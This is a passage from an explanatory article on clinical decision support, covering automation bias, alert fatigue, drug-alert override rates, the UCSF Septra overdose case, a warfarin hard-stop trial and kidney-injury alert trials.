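# Over-reliance, alert fatigue and clinician override in clinical decision support

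## How clinicians use decision support and how that use goes wrong

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician warnings, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Examples include pop-ups about drug interactions, programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms, and chatbots that propose diagnoses. In most of these uses the clinician makes the decision, so safety depends on whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice.

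Adam Hart, a nurse helping out in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, had to decide whether to follow a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software had flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without the extra fluid. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* uses the case to show why nurses should be willing to override the software. That seems right for this patient, but refusing fluids to a septic patient with healthy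 kidneys could do serious harm.

### Where the advice enters the work

The simplest CDS runs on if-then rules. If a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes, a box appears on the screen. The box is often an interruptive alert, which stops the workflow until the clinician responds.

Risk scores run in the background, without a clinician requesting them. A statistical model reads vital signs and laboratory results from the record, estimates the chance of a condition such as sepsis, and sends a warning when the estimate crosses a threshold. The warning may reach a nurse who is busy with another patient. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives, and that hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every one.

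Image-reading tools mark up a mammogram or colonoscopy video while the clinician views it. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, are mostly used by entering a question and getting a reply in prose. For instance, Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record.

Mistakes are harder to catch with some kinds of decision support than with others. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a radiologist can easily check a flagged region by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, so a busy doctor who checks it properly gains little from the advice. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial in the review tested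 the idea.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Advice is either right or wrong, and the clinician either follows it or doesn't.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, leading to a commission error | Appropriate override |

An override is a decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation, so all overrides, wise or foolish, belong in the right-hand column. Hart's refusal belongs at the bottom right if "the advice" means the fluids. The flag itself may have been correct, since the woman was plainly very ill.

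A commission error is the mistake of acting on wrong advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, describes one involving an automated dispensing cabinet. A nurse noticed that the cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record, but followed the screen. The patient received 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of 300 mg of Dilantin, a seizure drug, and by the next morning had a slow pulse and low blood pressure. A dispensing cabinet is not strictly CDS, but the mistake has the same form because the nurse saw contrary evidence and gave it less weight than the display.

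Omission errors do not fit in the table because the software gives no advice when it should have, and the clinician then misses the problem too. This counts as over-reliance only if the clinician would have looked harder without the software. That is nearly impossible to establish for a single patient, so a comparison group of clinicians working without the software is needed.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats appropriate reliance as the goal. It adopts a definition in which people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Calibrated reliance, a related concept, means relying on advice more when it is more likely to be right in the case at hand.

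### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a hospital runs a warning system on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) have the condition it looks for. If its sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it flags) is 80%, it flags 16 of them and misses 4. If its specificity (the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag) is 90%, it wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Staff see 114 alerts, of which 16 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is 14%.

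The PPV in this example is low mainly because the condition is rare; neither the sensitivity nor the specificity is terrible. Real systems have similar PPVs. Sánchez cites 12% for a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals deployed.

A perfect clinician would act on all 16 true alerts and dismiss all 98 false ones, for an override rate of 98/114, or 86%. A colleague with alert fatigue who dismissed 86% of the alerts without reading them would have the same override rate, but would on average dismiss about 14 of the 16 true ones. A hospital that tracks only overrides cannot tell these two clinicians apart, and the override rate also leaves out the 4 patients whom the system never flagged. Clinicians override most drug-safety alerts, but that fact alone does not show whether they are correctly rejecting false alerts or dismissing alerts without reading them.

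The second clinician may have alert fatigue, a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts that researchers attribute to the alerts' number, repetition or low value. To show this, reviewers have to determine which past alerts deserved a response.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, gives some more useful signs of excessive reliance, including accepting advice more often than the system is right and accepting wrong advice more readily than right advice. In the example above, anyone who acts on more than 14% of the alerts must be acting on some false ones. How much that matters depends on the action. Walking over to look at the patient takes a few minutes, but giving a litre of fluid unnecessarily may harm the patient.

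### When the pair does worse than the machine

Over-reliance and under-reliance both lower the accuracy of the clinician and the AI working together, and a short formula shows by how much:

accuracy of clinician plus AI = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of cases with right advice in which the clinician ends up right, and r is the same share for cases with wrong advice.

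Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases (p = 0.9), and the clinician using it is right in 95% of those cases (a = 0.95) and in 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong (r = 0.3). Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900, and the clinician accepts 855 of those answers and rejects 45. The clinician also corrects 30 of the AI's 100 errors, which brings the total to 885 and the accuracy to 0.885. If the same clinician scores 0.80 unaided, the AI clearly helps. But the AI alone scores 0.90, so the clinician's review slightly lowers its accuracy.

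With the other values fixed, r would have to exceed 0.45 for the pair to beat the AI alone. If the AI's accuracy fell below about 0.77, the clinician would do better without it. The formula counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. A doctor who prevents 30 fatal mistakes but introduces 45 trivial ones has done well, even though the total number of errors rises.

Measured values of a and r can be much worse. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, an experiment with an AI aid for diagnosing autism, participants were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held, participants would be right only 62.5% of the time even with an aid that was always right.

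Sánchez describes a similar result in a randomised trial of GPT-4, now an old model. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases in a vignette study, an experiment in which clinicians make decisions about written or simulated patients. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to the model, 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. These scores measure quality rather than shares of cases, so they can't be put directly into the formula, but physicians with access gained very little of the model's advantage. The trial did not measure why. The trial paper suggests poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions, which would make the problem largely one of under-reliance.

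### Where the idea of automation bias came from

Research on why people follow bad automated advice began in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or they passed a waypoint. Half of them had a monitoring aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to announce 6 out of 100 events, and it also gave 6 instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka had told these students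 that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18, which is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and all but one followed at least one. The aid was still worth having, because the students who used it gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100 overall, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

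Excessive trust explains this experiment poorly, because the students underrated the aid. They thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed them even with accurate gauges on the same screen.

Attention seems a better explanation, since the joystick task was continuous. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, meaning slack monitoring of a system that usually works, appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Clinicians on a hospital ward work under those conditions most of the day. However, more attention would not have saved the patient who got diltiazem, because the nurse did notice the mismatch. Skitka likewise distinguished people who never look at the other evidence from those who look and then discount it.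 More time might help clinicians who never look, but its effect on those who discount the evidence is less clear.

Clinicians may also accept advice unchecked because checking takes time and effort. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, a few participants had already noticed colleagues finding it easier to click and move on than to verify a result. One said that some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision". Skipping the check can be rational if the software is usually right and checking is slow. It saves time on most patients, but the few for whom the advice is wrong may be harmed.

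### What the Goddard review found in health care

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed this literature for medicine, and Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the review in full. The search covered all fields and narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 usable studies, most of them from health care and aviation. Most of the studies had found automation bias incidentally rather than setting out to study it.

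Four health-care studies were similar enough to pool. Three concerned electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and one concerned nurses checking drug-infusion orders for children. Clinicians who saw erroneous computer output made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), while those who worked without it made the same wrong decision on 172 of 407 (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. Clinicians often got these cases wrong unaided, so a doctor who agrees with a mistaken computer has not necessarily been misled by it.

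For that reason Goddard preferred a different measure, the share of cases in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. Four other studies reported rates between 6% and 11%. Two of them also found a net benefit, which helps explain why people kept building these systems. In one, 6% of cases went from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right. In the other, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% overall, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

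The most likely causes of over-reliance were trust in the system and low confidence in one's own judgement. Experience seemed to protect people somewhat, but not reliably. In a later mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Heavy workload usually increased reliance, but in one study people inspected the data more closely when trials were harder. Some studies also found that people monitored highly reliable systems less carefully. If that holds in clinics, r may fall as p rises, and a better AI would improve results less than the formula implies.

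The evidence on remedies was thin. Wrong advice did more damage when the screen displayed it prominently, and giving users information seemed safer than telling them what to do. Training and accountability helped in some experiments but not in others. Goddard also complained that few studies reported how often the system was right, so readers cannot tell whether its benefits outweighed its errors.

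More recent work has strengthened the evidence for the basic effect but has not settled its causes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI-based CDS. Incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of the 10 studies that examined it, and in 10 of 11 the clinicians' prior attitude to AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations. Only 5 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, which is necessary to trace how mistakes arise. Another 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that some clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations while others dismissed alerts. In some studies, trust collapsed after an error even though the system was performing within its expected range. A hospital that only urges its staff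 to trust AI more should therefore expect them to accept more incorrect advice along with the correct advice.

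## Drug safety alerts that are usually overridden

In 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. His evening medicines were supposed to include one pill of Septra, a common antibiotic, but a nurse gave him 38½. The hospital's software had flagged the overdose to a doctor and then to a pharmacist, and both had dismissed the alert. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed people involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

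### The UCSF overdose, step by step

The mistake began with a unit of measurement. As Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains, a pharmacist had asked the resident (a doctor in training) to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, the amount in one pill. She typed 160. But the ordering screen defaulted to the last unit used, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so she had actually ordered 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed. That works out at one pill per kilogram, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg:

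160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 pills

A resident clicked out of an overdose alert. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet. The pharmacist who processed the order also dismissed an alert. The number of alerts they were getting helps explain why. Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* puts the monthly total at 30,000 for UCSF's doctors and 160,000 for its pharmacists.

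Nothing marked these two alerts as unusually serious. Seegert (2015) writes in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, a report of a talk by Wachter, that the system could not distinguish a grave error from a trivial one. The doctor and the pharmacist also saw the number they expected, 160, and missed the unit.

A robot then counted out the pills and sealed them in bar-coded packets. In *The downsides of automating health care*, a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) argues that twenty years earlier a human pharmacist would probably have questioned the order while counting. This is a plausible guess. Counting pills by hand had worked as an unplanned safety check, and the robot removed it.

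The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for 10 months and was covering a ward she didn't know. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she had doubts and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided to scan the barcode on the first pill instead. The scan confirmed a dose of 39 pills. Levitt wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme, and gave him the pills. He didn't object, perhaps because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

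The scan could only check the pills against the resident's mistaken order, but Levitt took it as independent confirmation. Garcia later complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over (*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, The Hospitalist, 2016). He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Telling everyone at UCSF to be more sceptical of the computer might have helped Levitt, the nurse, who relied on the software too much. But it would hardly have made the doctor and the pharmacist, who relied on it too little, take their alerts more seriously.

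### How often clinicians override drug alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians override most drug alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the often-quoted figures of 90% or 95% are near the top of this range.

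Karen Nanji and colleagues studied which overrides were justified. They examined three years of inpatient alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of the allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. They judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. Livernois reports these results in *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*, but the title does not fit them. Nanji's team judged 40% of overrides inappropriate, and an inappropriate override often does no harm.

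Results differ widely between types of alert, which the overall figures don't show. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, lists Nanji's inpatient results for three types. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
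|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 29 |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 259 |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 10 |

Allergy alerts had the highest override rate, but clinicians made about nine times as many inappropriate overrides per 1,000 interaction alerts as per 1,000 allergy alerts. The 60% average must also include other types of alert, because all three types in the table are higher. Alerts about kidney function had the lowest share of overrides judged appropriate, at 2.2%.

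The same study can yield very different override rates depending on which alerts are counted. Poly and colleagues give the overall override rate in Nanji's study as 46.2%, not 73.3%, probably because they count more types of alert. Rates across their 23 studies range from that 46.2% to 96.2%.

The share of overrides judged appropriate varies even more, from 29.4% to 100% overall and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Some of this must reflect real differences between hospitals, but the researchers also used different standards. Each team wrote its own criteria, and pharmacists or physicians then reviewed the charts against them. In two studies in intensive care units, reviewers judged 0% and 84% of interaction overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but this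 only means that they applied their own team's criteria consistently.

The reasons clinicians enter are also not much help in judging whether an override was appropriate. "Will monitor" is among the most common, but clinicians can enter it simply because it is the quickest way to dismiss the alert, and it is a good reason only if someone then orders the relevant blood test.

A hospital can't safely borrow another hospital's list of useless alerts. At Nanji's hospital, nearly all overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate. In two Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were the type that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), although the reviewers assessed only 307 alerts. The Saudi hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medications ordered. Clinicians overrode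 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%.

Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review assessed clinical outcomes. Five of the 23 in Poly's review looked at adverse drug events, and the review lists all five as finding an increase with inappropriate overrides. In a study of antibiotic prescriptions summarised by AHRQ PSNet, overridden alerts were associated with dosing errors, and many of the overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. Overrides would be expected to increase harm, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate because very sick patients take more drugs, so they trigger more alerts and also have more adverse events whether or not doctors override the alerts.

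### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

"Alert fatigue" covers at least two explanations for bad overrides. One is overload, where a clinician has too much to process at once and misses important alerts along with the rest. Another is learned dismissal, where a clinician who has seen a long run of pointless alerts expects the next one to be pointless and stops reading.

Overload and learned distrust of alerts predict different behavior. A doctor who gets twelve useful alerts for one patient may handle them badly because there are too many, but has no reason to conclude that alerts are useless. A doctor who gets one irrelevant alert a day is not overloaded, but may well dismiss it unread after a few months. Cutting the number of alerts should help the first doctor, while the second needs alerts that are more often relevant.

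Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), a retrospective study of primary care clinicians. According to AHRQ PSNet, the clinicians overrode more alerts when there were several for the same patient, but overrides were not related to overall workload or to repeated exposure to the same alert. This suggests that the number of alerts per patient matters more than overall workload. It is also evidence against the simplest version of learned dismissal, in which clinicians respond less to an alert each time they see it.

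The study doesn't fully rule out learned dismissal. Patients with many alerts tend to take many drugs, and a long drug list triggers many minor interaction warnings. The number of alerts per patient may therefore partly reflect how little use the alerts are.

A near miss at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia fits both explanations. Doctors there saw far more alerts after the hospital changed its electronic record system in 2012, and they overrode almost all of them. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* reports that they missed a relevant warning among many trivial ones, and the patient received a drug that caused a potentially lethal reaction. Staff caught the mistake in time. The UCSF case is closer to learned dismissal, although the resident had learned partly from colleagues to dismiss alerts.

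Some inappropriate overrides may not come from fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. A tired clinician who clicks through everything should override all types of alert at similar rates. Perhaps clinicians read the interaction alerts but underestimated the danger, or the alerts explained it badly. If so, a hospital would do better to make the severity clearer than to cut the number of alerts.

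### How to measure alert fatigue

Researchers rarely specify how to identify alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. A project team can therefore cut alerts by a third and claim to have reduced alert fatigue without any evidence about whether doctors respond better to the remaining alerts.

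Ray's team recommends measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. Appropriate responses include acting on a good alert and dismissing a bad one. The fall has to last because a hard winter or a staff shortage can lower performance for a few weeks without any alert fatigue. The team says the proposal still needs testing.

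The appropriate response rate is clearly better than a count of overrides, but it barely distinguishes careful doctors from inattentive ones when most alerts are useless. If 5 of 100 alerts deserve action, a careful doctor might act on those 5 and correctly dismiss 93 of the other 95, for a rate of 98%. A doctor who dismisses all 100 unread would still score 95%, despite missing every alert that mattered. Calculating the rate separately for alerts that deserved action would fix this, since the two doctors would then score 100% and 0%.

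Many hospitals also lack a baseline, because they have been running drug alerts for years and have no record of how staff responded when the system was new. New staff may, in effect, start out fatigued. If the UCSF resident began ignoring alerts as soon as colleagues told her to, her responses might never have shown a decline.

### Better alerts and fewer of them

The most obvious remedy is to sort alerts by severity. Cockpit designers reserve prominent warnings for serious problems, and AHRQ PSNet's primer recommends that hospitals likewise let only severe alerts interrupt clinicians. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines an alert system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that separates outright contraindications from relative ones and uses passwords for overrides.

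In one of the hospitals that Poly's team covers, clinicians overrode 95.6% of interaction alerts and 96% of alerts about major interactions, so the severity classification apparently made no difference there. Severity tiers have to change what doctors see or have to do, because a label isn't enough if they have already stopped reading the alerts.

Making an alert harder to override can backfire or fail to catch the error. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* (2011) describes software for prescribing to children that makes the prescriber type an out-of-range dose a second time before the order can proceed. This should catch slips such as an extra zero. It probably would not have protected Garcia if it had required only the number, because the resident meant to type 160 and would have typed it again. Asking her to confirm 6,160 mg, or 38½ pills, would have been much more likely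 to prevent the error. A hard stop, which a doctor cannot dismiss in the ordinary way, would have blocked the order, but hard stops also block doctors who have good reason to proceed.

Removing low-value alerts addresses learned dismissal more directly. After its near miss, the Philadelphia hospital had pharmacists, doctors and other clinicians review the alerts and turn off those they thought irrelevant. Its associate chief medical information officer said this helped, but gave no figures. A similar programme in the Veterans Affairs system produced what AHRQ PSNet calls a small but meaningful reduction in alerts. *Improving Patient Safety by Reducing Alert Fatigue*, on the consumer website The People's Pharmacy, reports a more relevant result from St. Jude. After a team there changed the interaction warnings, doctors were less likely to override important ones.

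Removing a whole category of alerts may discard useful ones, even when nearly all the overrides are appropriate. At Nanji's hospital, 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but clinicians overrode only 51.9% of those alerts. Of every 1,000 alerts, they appropriately overrode about 509 and accepted 481. Deleting the category would mean missing any errors that the accepted alerts had caught. A better approach is to find out what the appropriate overrides had in common, such as a patient switching from one form of a drug to another, and stop the alert in those circumstances.

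Software developers also have reason to leave alerts on, because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. Helen Haskell, a patient-safety advocate, told KFF Health News that doctors should always get warnings about certain drugs and interactions. That is reasonable if the list is short, but the pressure is usually to lengthen it. Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues (2020) began the project described in *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* after interruptive alerts rose persistently at their institution while staff kept requesting new ones. Adding an alert is an easy way to respond to an accident, but it interrupts people dealing with other patients.

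Patient-specific filtering keeps the alert rule but uses the patient's record to narrow when it applies. A warning that a drug can damage the kidneys could appear only if the patient's blood tests suggest a high risk. A morphine dose that would be alarming in most patients may be normal in advanced cancer, so the software could take the diagnosis into account. Many clinicians override allergy alerts because the patient has already tolerated the drug, which the software could often find in the record. However, an out-of-date drug list or a missing diagnosis can make the filter wrong without anyone noticing.

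Hospitals can also send alerts to someone with more time to judge them. A 2019 review by Hussain and colleagues, as summarised by AHRQ PSNet, found that the most successful way to reduce alert fatigue was role tailoring, which means giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts. This can spare physicians many unhelpful alerts, but pharmacists still have to read the ones sent to them. UCSF's pharmacists were already getting more than five times as many alerts as its doctors when a pharmacist missed Garcia's overdose.

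Software can also warn doctors without interrupting them, by putting a note beside the order or showing a coloured signal like the traffic lights that some Kenyan clinics use. This suits minor interactions, where missing the warning does little harm. It is unsuitable for an error as serious as a 39-fold overdose, so the hospital still has to sort alerts correctly by severity first.

The best way to prevent some errors is to improve the ordering system's defaults, which doesn't give clinicians another warning to read. If UCSF's ordering screen had not carried over the previous unit, the resident's 160 would have been in the unit she intended. AHRQ PSNet describes another hospital that changed its default for phenytoin, a seizure drug, from three doses a day to one after an error with the drug.

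### Filters that learn from past overrides

Reviewing alerts one by one is slow, so some people want to automate it. Wachter described an idea he heard from the team behind IBM's Watson, in which software would detect that clinicians always dismiss a particular alert for a particular kind of patient, and would stop showing it. A typical machine-learning version would train a model on past alerts, each labeled as accepted or overridden, with details of the drug, dose, patient and clinician. The model would estimate the probability that a clinician will override the next alert, and the software would suppress the alert if that probability was above some threshold, say 95%.

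The labels record what clinicians did, and clinicians are often wrong. At Nanji's hospital they overrode 682 of every 1,000 interaction alerts, and 259 of those overrides were inappropriate. The developers of a filter that predicted every override could report 100% accuracy, even though it would hide all 682 alerts, including the 259 that needed a response. The filter would do even worse with the kidney alerts, because 97.8% of the overrides it learned from would be mistakes.

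Defenders of such filters can reply that the doctors were ignoring those 259 alerts anyway, so hiding them would do little harm and might leave more attention for the other 318. On this view, the fair comparison is with what fatigued doctors do now, not with an ideal doctor who reads everything. This reply is stronger than it first appears, but it assumes that the doctors would have kept ignoring the same alerts. If they overrode them because of fatigue, they might have read some of the 259 if the system had shown fewer alerts. Hiding an alert also prevents anyone from learning from how doctors respond to it.

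A model may also handle rare, extreme errors badly, because it will have seen few 39-fold overdoses and must generalise from ordinary dose alerts. In one intensive care study that Poly's team lists, clinicians overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. A filter that used only the type of alert might therefore classify nearly all dose alerts as noise. A safer filter would need to account for the size of the overdose, and a hospital would be wise to exempt the largest overdoses from filtering.

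A better approach is to train the filter on whether the override was appropriate, as judged by pharmacists who have read the chart. This is expensive, and the gap between 0% and 84% in similar units suggests that the choice of criteria would strongly shape the filter. But it avoids treating every click as correct. The antibiotic study that AHRQ PSNet summarises did something similar by hand. It reviewed the prescriptions behind overridden alerts, looked for actual overdoses, and used the results to eliminate some of the useless alerts.

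Software can filter out some false alarms without data on past overrides. Wachter describes a child in intensive care who sets off a heart-rate alarm by brushing his teeth. The monitor registers 200 beats a minute while his blood pressure stays the same, which Wachter says is physiologically impossible. Software that compared the two readings could suppress the alarm.

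## When alerts do harm: a drug-interaction hard stop and a kidney-injury warning

Since clinicians dismiss most drug alerts, a hospital might make its most important ones harder to dismiss. It might also add alerts for problems that doctors keep missing. Researchers have tested both ideas in large randomised trials, and in each, some patients in the alert group unexpectedly fared worse.

### Blocking warfarin with an antibiotic

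Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic (also sold as Septra) that Pablo Garcia received in overdose. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered this one of very few drug interactions that really matter, according to Penn Medicine. He so chose it to test a "nearly hard stop", which blocks an order unless the clinician uses a deliberately inconvenient workaround.

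In August 2006 Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the stop or to a control group. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, if a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, a pop-up appeared and the order did not go through. The clinician could override the stop by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Anyone with a different reason had to phone the pharmacy.

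Accounts of the control group differ. According to Penn Medicine, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber, which was the hospitals' existing practice. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?*, prescribers saw an ordinary pop-up that was easy to override.

With the hard stop, clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But two patients in the hard-stop group got the antibiotic late, and two others got warfarin late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, about a month early.

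David Bates, a patient-safety researcher in Boston, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the delays in giving the antibiotic were especially worrying because it is the best drug for some serious infections. He thought these patients faced more danger from waiting than from taking the two drugs together.

The trial counted a response as successful ("desired") if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. A doctor who switched to a safer antibiotic counted, but so did one who meant to phone the pharmacy, got distracted and ordered nothing. Strom thought the delays had probably happened in this second way, so the trial may have counted some of them as successes. The 10-minute limit could also have been unfair to the control group. If a pharmacist phoned after 15 minutes and the doctor then changed the order, the change would not have counted.

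At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given about 26 desired responses to the 194 alerts. The hard stop therefore produced about 85 more, along with four known delays, or one delay for every 21 changed orders. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many bleeds the 85 changes prevented, which we can't tell from a count of orders.

The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored the patients.

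### When a hard stop is worth having

Blocking an order helps if the order is a mistake and hurts if it isn't. Let q be the share of blocked orders that are mistakes, H the average harm prevented by blocking a mistake, and D the average harm caused by blocking a justified order. The stop does more good than harm if

q·H > (1 − q)·D

A defensible hard stop covers orders that almost no patient needs (high q) and that are nearly certain to cause serious harm if they go through (high H). It also gives clinicians who have a good reason for the order a fast way past the stop (low D).

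The warfarin stop did poorly on all of these. Even with pharmacists phoning prescribers, about 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals received both drugs, and some, such as patients with HIV, had good reason to. The combination makes bleeding more likely but far from certain. The process for getting past the stop was also deliberately slow.

Strom's own example of a justified hard stop is one that blocks isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. The harm is grave, and treatment for acne can be delayed. Garcia's overdose is another good candidate, because doctors would so rarely want such a dose that requiring a phone call would be a small burden.

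If doctors could override the hard stop with one click, they would soon dismiss it like any other alert. It might be better to keep the override difficult but make sure the order doesn't get lost. For example, the software could hold the blocked order open and page a pharmacist automatically, so that a distracted doctor would not leave a patient untreated for three days.

There is still a good case for interrupting clinicians. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts. Every study of passive alerts in the review had a positive result, but none was randomised. Although the review also cites the warfarin trial as a warning, a hospital that replaced all its pop-ups with passive notes beside the order would be relying on weaker evidence.

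### Pop-ups about failing kidneys

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients have it, usually without symptoms, and doctors note fewer than half of these cases in the medical record. F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist now at Yale, thought that doctors were missing the diagnosis and that software could alert them to it. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports that his first trial of such alerts, with 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania, found no difference in kidney function, dialysis or deaths.

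A second, larger trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), randomised 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. The software checked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever someone with authority to write orders opened the chart. Clinicians could use it to add the diagnosis to the problem list or open a set of suggested tests. A clinician who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the pop-up again for 48 hours, but colleagues treating the same patient still did. The median patient had seven such clinicians.

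Wilson's team tried to make the alert harmless. The suggested orders left out intravenous fluids, for instance, because fluids can hurt some patients.

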